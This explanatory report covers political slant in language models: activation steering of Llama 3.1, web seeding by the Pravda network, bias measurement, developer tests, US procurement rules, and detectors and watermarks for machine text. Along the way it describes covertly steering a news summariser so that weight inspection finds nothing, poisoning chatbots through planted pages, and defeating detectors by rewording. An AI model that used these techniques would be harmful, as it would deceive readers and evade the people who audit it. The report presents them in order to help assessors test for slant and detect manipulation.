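Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts through it and looked for the parts whose activations best distinguished the two. The single best part could sort the texts with 90% accuracy. For each useful part, they subtracted the average activation on one side's texts from the average on the other's. The result is a direction, v, that points from one ideology to the other. When the model answered a question, they added a multiple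 of it:

new activation = old activation + α · σ · v

Here σ adjusts for how much the part's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements. In English, the model's answers moved the intended way under all 11 wordings of the request. The directions came from English text but also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

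Outside English, steering often damaged the model. In Turkish, moderately strong steering towards liberal answers raised the average number of unusable replies from fewer than one to about 33 of the 62. A news site would notice a summariser that failed half the time, so an adversary would have to steer it less strongly. Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering on one small model with forced-choice questions, so it's uncertain how well it would work on a long news summary.

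This method can leave the weights exactly as the developer published them, so an inspector who compared the downloaded file with the original would find no difference. The inspector needs to examine the program that runs the model, or test the complete system's answers as the site receives them.

### Seeding the web

An adversary with no access to a model can still try to influence it by publishing web pages. Developers may collect the pages as training text, in which case the effect could last for the life of the model. A chatbot may also retrieve the pages when it searches the web to answer a question, but that effect ends once the search stops returning them.

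The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* puts their output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone seems to read them, and The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be meant for chatbots rather than people. Targeting large language models (LLMs) in this way is called "LLM grooming".

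The following month, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about 34% of the time, debunked them 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

A competing explanation is that the chatbots had little else to draw on. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, so a search returns whatever fringe pages exist. Few serious newspapers write about a village rumour or an invented scandal, and a chatbot that searches for one may find only pages by the people who made it up. On this account, most of the problem would exist even if nobody had tried to influence chatbots, and more reliable reporting on neglected subjects would do more good than alarm about Russian manipulation.

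The links in NewsGuard's test show that some chatbots retrieved the network's pages, but they don't show that its articles had affected any model's training. The test included only stories that the network had spread, so there was no comparison with equally obscure falsehoods that it hadn't spread. The stories also existed elsewhere, because the network copies its material. The 34% applies to questions about selected false claims, which ordinary users may rarely ask.

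Both explanations can be true. Lawfare describes some failures as the accidental result of stories spreading through fringe outlets and others as the product of deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. A sensible propagandist would look for data voids, where a planted page has less competition, because an established fact with thousands of good sources is a much harder target.

A better test would pair each story from the network with a similar falsehood that the network hadn't carried and that had about as much reliable coverage. If chatbots did worse on the network's stories, seeding would be the more likely cause. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help show whether the falsehoods had reached the models' training data. Until someone does this, data voids seem the safer explanation for most of the wrong answers, with seeding making the problem worse by an unknown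 amount.

Seeding is also a poor way to create the general slant that Vale's supplier wants. NewsGuard tested for particular false claims but didn't test whether the chatbots had come to favour Russia's position on other subjects.

### When tuning is open

The same fine-tuning can produce an honest product or a deceptive one. A political party that puts its name on its own summariser deceives nobody about the slant, and neither does a conservative magazine that sells one following its editorial line. Similarly, Rozado (2024) publicly released left-leaning, right-leaning and "depolarizing" models for *The political preferences of LLMs*, under labels that stated their purpose.

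There is a good case for allowing this. People have long bought newspapers with known loyalties, and they can discount what they read or choose another paper. A ban would also require someone to define the neutral position that models must keep to. That is hard, because even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where OpenAI had left it.

In 2023 Rozado himself raised the main objection, that people may flock to chatbots that confirm their opinions and society may become more polarised as a result. He would prefer AI systems to stay neutral on questions that evidence can't settle, such as abortion or the death penalty. His objection is a reason to want good neutral models to be available, but hardly a reason to forbid a party from having a model tuned to its views. He also objects to systems that claim to be neutral while taking sides, but this applies only to concealed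 tuning.

A slanted model can still do harm when its slant is disclosed. The persuasion experiments found that people can change their minds even when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. But disclosure lets them decide whether to listen, a chance that readers of Vale's secretly tuned summaries never get.

The label also has to be accurate, which is difficult because fine-tuning a model on one political topic can shift its answers on others. A business group could truthfully announce that its assistant favours free markets without knowing that the training had also changed its answers on crime and schooling. Users would then get slants they had not agreed to. Before publishing such a label, the group should test the model on topics well outside economics and report the results.

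On a news site, the notice must appear where people read the summaries. If the supplier mentions the tuning only in a contract, it informs the operator but not the public.

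## Measuring a model's political slant

Slant is a lean towards one side compared with a stated baseline. A business group that wants to label its assistant honestly has to measure it, and so does a news site that suspects its supplier. The procedure is much the same for both:

1. Choose the baseline, such as the model before tuning, equal treatment of two parties, the evidence, or public opinion.
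2. Write matched questions that differ only in the side they concern, such as one article about Senator Vale and the same article about her rival.
3. Ask each question in several wordings.
4. Collect free text as well as forced choices, and include the kind of task that people will use the model for.
5. Have the answers scored by people or programs that don't know which side each one concerns.
6. Report how much the results vary as well as their average.

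Published tests have often left out the varied wordings and the free text, and their results are much less reliable for it.

### What counts as neutral

People who accuse a model of bias often disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Suppose 60% of adults in some country believe human activity causes most of the current global warming, and a model always says that it does. The model agrees with the evidence, but it also leans to one side of public opinion, since 40% of adults would have answered differently. A test of equal treatment would ask the model for an essay on each side and compare them. The model would fail if it added warnings only to the essay denying human influence, even if every warning was accurate.

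Each of these baselines has a weakness. Public opinion changes from year to year and can be wrong about facts. Evidence can't settle moral questions. Equal treatment requires someone to decide which sides deserve it, and a dispute may have five sides or only one with any support. The labels "left" and "right" can also mislead. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that France's National Front, usually called far right, supported left-leaning economic policies. The paper separates economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, because a model that leans left on one and right on another would look centrist on a single scale.

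Another approach is to ask readers whether a model's answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Because both groups perceived it, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance, but it shows how readers perceive the answers, not whether the answers are wrong.

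Nobody is likely to settle this dispute, and an assessor often doesn't need to. To find out whether a supplier tuned a summariser, the news site can use the original model as its baseline without deciding whether that model was neutral. A public claim that a model is unbiased is harder to defend, and it means little without a stated baseline.

### Political questionnaires

The most common test is the Political Compass Test, a quiz designed for people and used in the steering experiment described earlier. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and the respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Each answer adds a weight to either an economic score, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), or a social score, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The test's makers don't publish the weights,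 so Gurgurov and colleagues used a reverse-engineered version, in which 17 propositions count towards the economic score and 45 towards the social one.

Researchers apply the test to a model by putting each proposition in a prompt and recording the option the model picks. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had done this. Ten forced the model to pick an option, and only three went beyond repeating the prompt to check whether the results held when it was changed.

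The researchers then tested ten models from 2023 without forcing them to choose. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked a single option, and even the most compliant model failed to do so for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Setting out both sides is a reasonable response for a chatbot, but the quiz can't score it. Researchers who force a choice measure how the model behaves under an instruction that ordinary users seldom give.

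Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each proposition, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. The gap between these two results is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

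The answers changed again when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to write free text that took a clear stance, such as blog posts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. This one-way pattern suggests that some of the "opinions" in the quiz reflected only a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposed.

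Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the quiz could indicate the general direction of their slant. It isn't reliable enough to give a precise position or to compare two models a point apart.

A Political Compass Test score cannot show that someone has tampered with a model. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,693 test results from four small open-weight models and their fine-tuned versions. Settings that control how randomly a model picks its words barely affected the scores, but prompt wording and fine-tuning often changed them. Half of the fine-tuning datasets contained political text. Those datasets significantly changed a score in 24 of 32 comparisons, and the nonpolitical datasets did so in 26 of 32.

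These counts don't show that the two kinds of text moved the scores equally far or in the same direction. Political text can also be balanced, so the result is consistent with the economics experiment described earlier, in which slanted answers moved GPT-4.1 much further than balanced ones. But it means a supplier who trained a summariser only on harmless examples could fail a before-and-after test with this quiz, so the news site needs a third version for comparison, tuned on neutral material of the same kind.

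### Answers that change with the user

Questionnaires use fixed wording, but real users reveal something about themselves when they ask a question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust the political slant of their answers to such clues. They asked seven open-weight and three closed models about ten subjects, including immigration and gun control, with American, British and Australian versions of the questions. They took the neutral wordings from each country's national election survey.

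In one part of the experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%.

| | Reversals in multiple choice | Reversals in free text | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
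| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Individual models differ widely from the averages. GPT-6 Luna reversed itself in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Because GPT-6 Luna made nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals, "closed models are steadier" would be a poor summary of the results.

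The free-text figures are less certain because AI judges scored the answers. The open-weight models' reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. When people checked 200 answers, they placed the text on the same side as the judges 80.5% of the time. The average shift in stance was much more stable and remained significant with each judge alone. Some reversals may also be defensible, since contested terms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

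Every model with enough usable answers gave more liberal answers to users described as liberal and more conservative answers to users described as conservative, with a gap of 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini was left out of this comparison because only 59% of its answers were usable. It failed to answer more often for conservative users than for liberal ones, a difference that an assessor could miss by discarding missing answers.

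A larger study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people such as a sports coach or a historian. With the further conditions described below, this produced more than 260 million answers. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but the share of the chart they covered ranged from 14% to 49% depending on the model. Larger models generally covered more of the chart.

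The researchers then added a political label to every persona. The label "right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the expected direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved by 4.7 points on the economic scale and 7.2 on the social scale, more than a third of the social scale's length. The label "left-libertarian" worked less well, and three of the four small models moved to the right on economics instead.

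A model that can play an authoritarian isn't necessarily biased. Bernardelle and colleagues also used synthetic personas that don't represent any real population, so the spread in their results doesn't show what actual users would see. It does show that a single score captures little of a model's range. Results also vary with the language of the quiz. Gurgurov and colleagues gave it to seven models in 14 languages and found significant differences between languages for every model. Aya Expanse 8B, for example, scored as authoritarian and right-wing in Turkish, while its results in other languages were spread around the centre.

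A single score can't describe a model's political slant. A chatbot that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that tells both liberals and conservatives they are right could both average zero. The second wouldn't move anyone towards a particular party, but it would give its users very different accounts of the same issue. Evaluators would detect this only by varying the user's politics.

### The developers' own tests

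In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test that replaces quiz questions with the kind of requests users make.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. An AI grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Charged liberal prompts produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

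This score measures how much bias an answer contains but not which party it helps, so two models with opposite slants could get the same result. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) argued that the company's talk of objectivity doesn't match what its paper contains. The list of faults partly supports this, since two of the five concern how the model treats the user's opinion.

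Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for a persuasive essay in favor of each party's health policy. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Separate scores measure how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
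|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models under test. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This probably makes Claude's dual role less of a concern, though the two AI graders could share a bias. The difference in system prompts is a bigger problem for the ranking. Claude ran with its own, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The test covers mainly American politics and only single exchanges. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and has released the test for others to run.

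All six models now have successors, and a different method has produced less balanced results for two newer ones. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the Washington Post examined answers on about 29 sensitive issues. It found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 took a left-leaning view 43% of the time, presented both sides 47% of the time and never presented only the right's view. These findings don't contradict the paired tests, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks a direct question. The Post's categories also don't show how often the evidence supported the left-leaning answer.

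### What US agencies ask of vendors

US federal purchasing rules draw on two of the competing baselines. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful about facts, which is an evidence baseline, and ideologically neutral, which is closer to equal treatment. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for applying these principles that December, but did not specify which principle takes priority when the evidence favours one side.

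Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs, none of which measures slant. They can also choose to ask for the results of bias tests. The memorandum suggests using matched pairs of prompts for these tests but sets no pass mark. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises them for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

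The neutrality requirement has since become less uniform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the draft's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. A software industry group had asked for this kind of standard, arguing that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate. The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October requires compliance with both principles and provides contract templates that each part of the department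 can adapt.

The GSA clause is weaker on principle but stronger in one practical respect, because the government reserves the right to run its own tests of models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content." Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output noticeably more biased. These terms don't bind news sites, but a news site would do well to include both in its contract with its supplier.

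### Scoring summaries about Senator Vale

The news site can test its summariser with its own articles. An editor makes two versions of each article, identical except that one is about Vale and the other is about her rival, with the party names swapped to match. After the summariser has summarised both, someone replaces the names, parties and pronouns in the summaries with neutral labels, and raters score each summary from −5 (very unfavourable to the politician) to +5 (very favourable). The raters should also see the original article, masked in the same way, so that they can notice if the summary leaves out the clinic.

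For each pair, the difference is

d = score of the Vale summary − score of the rival's summary

Suppose the average difference is +0.6, in Vale's favour, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs gives the standard error, an estimate of how far chance alone would typically move the average. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

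| Pairs of articles | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | −0.03 to 1.23 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.18 to 1.02 |
| 360 | 0.11 | 0.39 to 0.81 |

With 40 pairs, the site can't rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slant of size δ when the standard deviation is s, it needs about 8(s/δ)² pairs. That is roughly 90 pairs for a slant of 0.6 and 360 for a slant of 0.3. Matching greatly reduces the number of articles needed. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3, comparing 90 articles about Vale with 90 unrelated articles about her rival would give a standard error of 0.45. That is more than double the matched test's standard error, because some articles are harsher than others.

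Five runs of the same article through the summariser still count as one pair, so the site should average them before analysing the results. It should also treat several articles about one scandal as a single story. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each contested-term question five times, but their main test compared 23 combinations of subject and country.

The site also has to run the original model on the same articles. If that model favours Vale by 0.5, the supplier's tuning accounts for only 0.1. The site should repeat the test with other politicians from both parties, because if the rival is a man, the model may be reacting to gender. If only Vale's summaries differ, her name may be the trigger.

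Failing to find a slant doesn't show that there is none. The site should decide beforehand how large a slant it would tolerate, say 0.3, and call the summariser acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3. With a standard deviation of 2, that takes about 180 pairs even if the measured average is exactly zero.

A summariser can also average zero while favouring Vale on taxes and her rival on policing, so the site should look at each subject separately. If it checks 20 subjects at the 95% level, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Before confronting the supplier, the site should retest any subject that stands out, using new articles.

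## Telling machine-written text from human writing

A news site can test its own summariser with matched articles, but when a stranger posts a story about Senator Vale taking a bribe, the site has only the text. A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but even a correct estimate doesn't show whether the story is true. Detectors can be very accurate on long texts from a model they were built to detect, and much less accurate on short posts from an unfamiliar model.

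### Grover

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early detector, which was also a generator. The paper describes the contest between propagandists and platforms as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants stories that spread or persuade, and that look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier tries to sort real stories from fake ones. It can collect as many real articles as it likes, but only a few from any particular adversary. Platforms are in much the same position, because they can train a detector on the stories posted by an account they have blocked, but have no stories from a new account.

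To simulate an adversary, the researchers built Grover, a model with the same design and size as GPT-2. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 outlets, giving it each article's outlet, date, authors and headline along with the text. During training they left out some of these parts at random, so Grover learned to write any missing part from the rest. A user could supply a headline, an outlet and a date and get an article in that outlet's style. Grover could then invent an author and write a more fitting headline.

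Paid raters scored 100 articles of each kind from 1 to 3, with three people rating each article. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19 for trustworthiness, and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. Grover saw only the headline and other details of each propaganda article and wrote a new text to match. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though raters scored Grover's imitations of mainstream news lower than real mainstream articles. Raters judged trustworthiness by whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a criterion that Zellers and colleagues acknowledge emphasises style.

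To build the verifier, the researchers took a copy of Grover from an earlier point in its training and taught it to label articles as human or machine, using 5,000 articles of each kind. It correctly labeled 92% of new articles, where guessing would get half right. The best detectors built on other models, such as GPT-2 and Google's BERT, reached 73% according to the paper's summary, but about 70% in its detailed results for single articles from the largest version of Grover.

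Grover's accuracy rose to 99% when it was given a human-written and a machine-written article with the same headline and only had to classify which was which, but platforms seldom have such pairs.

### Why Grover could recognise its own writing

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A program that samples words according to those probabilities will occasionally pick an odd one. Grover was trained only on human writing, so an odd word left it continuing a text unlike those it was trained on, and its next choices were more likely to be odd too. The text resembled human writing less as it got longer.

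The usual remedy is to cut off the unlikely words. The program ranks the possible next words, keeps just enough of the top ones to make up, say, 96% of the total probability, and chooses among those. The result reads better, but it leaves a different mark. Suppose a human writer's next word falls within that top 96% with probability 0.96. The chance that 100 words in a row all do so is

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

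Only about 1.7% of human passages of that length would contain none of the discarded words, and a typical one would contain about four. The machine's passages never contain any. For a 500-word article, the chance that a human writer would avoid them all falls to roughly one in 700 million. This calculation assumes that words occur independently, which they don't, but the gap between human and machine text certainly widens with length.

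A detector can use this clue only if it can predict which words the generator would have discarded. Another copy of Grover can do this almost exactly. BERT ranks words differently, so it misplaces the boundary between kept and discarded words. Zellers and colleagues think this is why Grover did best, although they didn't prove it. They also found no setting that removed every trace, because keeping more of the unlikely words brought back the drift.

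Grover had an advantage only when the detector was at least as large as the generator. The table shows the share of single articles that each detector labelled correctly.

| Detector | Articles by the largest Grover | Articles by the medium Grover | Articles by the smallest Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Medium Grover | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Smallest Grover | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

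Detection accuracy also depended on training the detector with examples of the generator's output. When the researchers trained a detector on between 16 and 256 articles by the largest Grover model, and no other machine text, it did no better than guessing. Adding several thousand articles by the medium Grover model raised its accuracy to about 78%. A platform facing a new adversary would therefore benefit greatly from also training its detector on text from a weaker model related to the adversary's, if it could find one.

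Zellers and colleagues used these results to argue for releasing Grover. They estimated that anyone could build a similar model for about $35,000, including data, so withholding it would not stop a serious adversary but would deprive everyone else of the best available detector. They released the models to researchers and suggested that platforms scan news articles at upload, with people making the final decision in case the software flagged genuine news.

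The point about cost was good, but the claim that Grover would remain an effective detector against much larger generators was weaker, since the smallest version mislabelled more than a quarter of the articles in the test against the largest. The argument is also hard to extend to a world with many capable models, because a defender would need a detector for each of them and wouldn't know which model an adversary had used.

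### Scores, classifiers and watermarks

Detectors now belong to three broad families. Those in the simplest family compute a statistical score. They pass the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word was, for example by averaging the logarithm of its probability:

score = (1/N) Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

Here N is the number of words. Machine text tends to use more probable words, so it gets a higher score. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, mention an early tool of this kind, which displays the probability of every word so that a person can look for suspicious passages. Scoring requires no training examples, but it works best when the scoring model resembles the generator. It can also mistake formulaic human writing, such as a standard legal notice, for machine text because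 nearly every word is predictable.

Trained classifiers, such as Grover's detector, learn from labelled examples of human and machine text, so they can pick up patterns that nobody thought to define. But they may learn the habits of particular generators instead of what human writing is like, as the makers of one early classifier found. Commercial detection software also relies on habits of style. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions that such software can look for frequent use of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly", though some people write this way too.

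A watermark is a pattern that the generator's operator deliberately adds to the text. A watermark test checks for that known pattern, whereas scores and classifiers rely on whatever traces a model happens to leave.

### How a watermark test works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark text as a model writes it, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, the program feeds the previous token into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount. This tips the choice towards a green token when several words would do equally well, but makes almost no difference when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

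Readers notice nothing. But anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without needing access to the model. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing of the lists would use about γT green tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the text is above what chance would produce.

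If a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25), a 200-token text would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 90, then z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which in theory happens to 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Short texts are harder to detect. A 40-token post with the same proportion of green tokens (18 of 40) has a z of only 2.9, which is below the detection threshold. At that proportion, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold.

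In the researchers' own test, which used a small model and a green list covering half the vocabulary, the method caught 98.4% of 200-token texts. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, including passages the model had memorised from human writers.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the false positive rate, the share of innocent texts that a test wrongly flags, can be higher in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition is one possible cause. If "Senator Vale" is a green pair, an article that uses her name 30 times will collect 30 green tokens whoever wrote it. Counting each pair only once solves this problem, but an assessor should still run the test on a large set of texts known to be written by people before relying on a threshold.

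Claude's watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between similarly likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Over many texts, each word appears as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. According to Nature Asia, an evaluation on about 20 million answers from Google's Gemini suggested that this kind of watermark does not reduce quality. Another mode makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly reduces quality.

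A match means only that Claude probably helped produce the text at some point. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A translation also carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word of it. An honest reporter's story about Vale could therefore test positive after Claude translated it. A text that doesn't match may still come from another company's model, which would have a different key.

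Watermarks also work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times that Iran and China had built their autonomous influence campaigns on open Chinese models. A propagandist who runs such a model privately has no reason to add a watermark.

### Short posts, other languages and newer models

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested detection across many languages and kinds of text. They built two classifiers by fine-tuning Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 on two different collections of human and machine text. They counted a text as machine-written only if one classifier was completely certain that it was and the other was not completely certain that a human wrote it.

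| Test texts | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| News articles in 11 languages | 74.4% | 0.9% |
| Social media posts in 22 languages | 49.9% | 1.1% |
| Student essays and news in 4 languages | 98.5% | 5.8% |
| Texts of many kinds in 15 languages | 51.9% | 0.3% |

The detectors missed half of the machine-written social media posts. Their results on the essays and news in four languages look excellent except in the last column, which shows that they wrongly flagged about one human text in 17 as machine-written. A single accuracy figure would combine these two kinds of error, so an assessor should always ask for both the share of machine-written text missed and the share of human text wrongly flagged.

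Averages can also hide differences between languages. One of the two classifiers wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, and the researchers had to disregard its high-confidence results in those languages. A platform that used it everywhere would have wrongly flagged Russian speakers much more often than most other users.

These figures are out of date because all the machine text came from models that existed before March 2025. Grover's results give good reason to expect a classifier to do worse on a model it has never seen, though some newer models may have habits that are easy to spot. Anyone checking text from a 2026 model should first test the detector on that model's output, in the same language and at the same length as the suspect posts. This problem affects watermarks less because detecting them doesn't depend on a model's style.

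Rewording weakens every kind of detector to some extent. Wei and colleagues describe work in which rewriting kept a text's deceptive meaning but changed the surface features that detectors rely on. Anthropic expects its watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A text that passes a detector may therefore still be machine-written.

### How false alarms outnumber real finds

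When machine-written text is rare, most of the posts flagged by even a good detector can be human-written. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag 9,000 machine-written posts and 9,900 human-written ones.

| | Machine-written | Written by people | Total |
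|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 1% of a million posts are machine-written, a detector might catch about 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the human posts. Only about 48% of the posts it flags would then be machine-written, because there are 99 times as many human posts. If half of the million posts were machine-written, that share would rise to about 99%. With machine text at 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be right.

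Macko and colleagues report that at least 93% of the texts their method flagged were machine-written, as were more than 99% of the flagged social media posts. But machine-written text made up at least half of every test set, and 87% of the social media posts. At the same error rates, on a platform where the true share is 1%, only about 32% of flagged posts would be machine-written.

They also applied the method to social media posts that matched claims examined by fact-checkers. It flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. From the 93% figure they concluded that machines had written or modified at least 1.7% of the posts from 2023. That reasoning is unsafe, because the 93% comes from test sets full of machine text. A better estimate corrects for both kinds of error:

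true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)

If nearly all the flags from 2021 were false alarms, the false positive rate was about 0.93%. With the 49.9% detection rate for social media posts, the corrected estimate is (1.85 − 0.93) ÷ (49.9 − 0.93), or about 1.9%. This is close to the uncorrected 1.85% only because the machine-written posts the method missed happen to offset the false alarms.

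The same doubt applies to their comparison of languages. They flagged 4.7% of Polish posts, the highest share for any language, and suggest that such places need special protection. They may be right, but a false positive rate of 4% in Polish would explain most of that result, and their check would have missed it because it looked for rates above 10%.

A watermark test can avoid most of these false alarms. At the theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag only about 30 of the 990,000 human posts. But it would miss every machine-written post that was too short or came from a model that doesn't watermark its text.

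How a platform should act on a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Deleting the 18,900 flagged posts would be unfair, because more than half were written by people, perhaps including constituents with genuine complaints about Vale. Using the flags to decide where to look next is much easier to defend, because the share of machine-written posts is 48 times as high among flagged posts as on the platform as a whole. Investigators can then examine other evidence, such as how the accounts behave and which ones act together.

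### Machine-written text can be true

Even if a detector correctly identifies the story about Vale's bribe as machine-written, the site still doesn't know whether she took one. Schuster and colleagues argue that no detector can settle this from style alone. People often write differently when they lie, and researchers had used those differences to find false statements by human authors. But a language model writes in much the same style whatever its user intends, so its text lacks those differences.

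Schuster and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell true machine-written text from false. They gave Grover CNN articles and questions about them, then labelled its one-sentence answers as true or false. A detector trained on these examples was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that success came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. On short answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. It was better at telling Grover's answers from human-written ones, which it did correctly 83% of the time.

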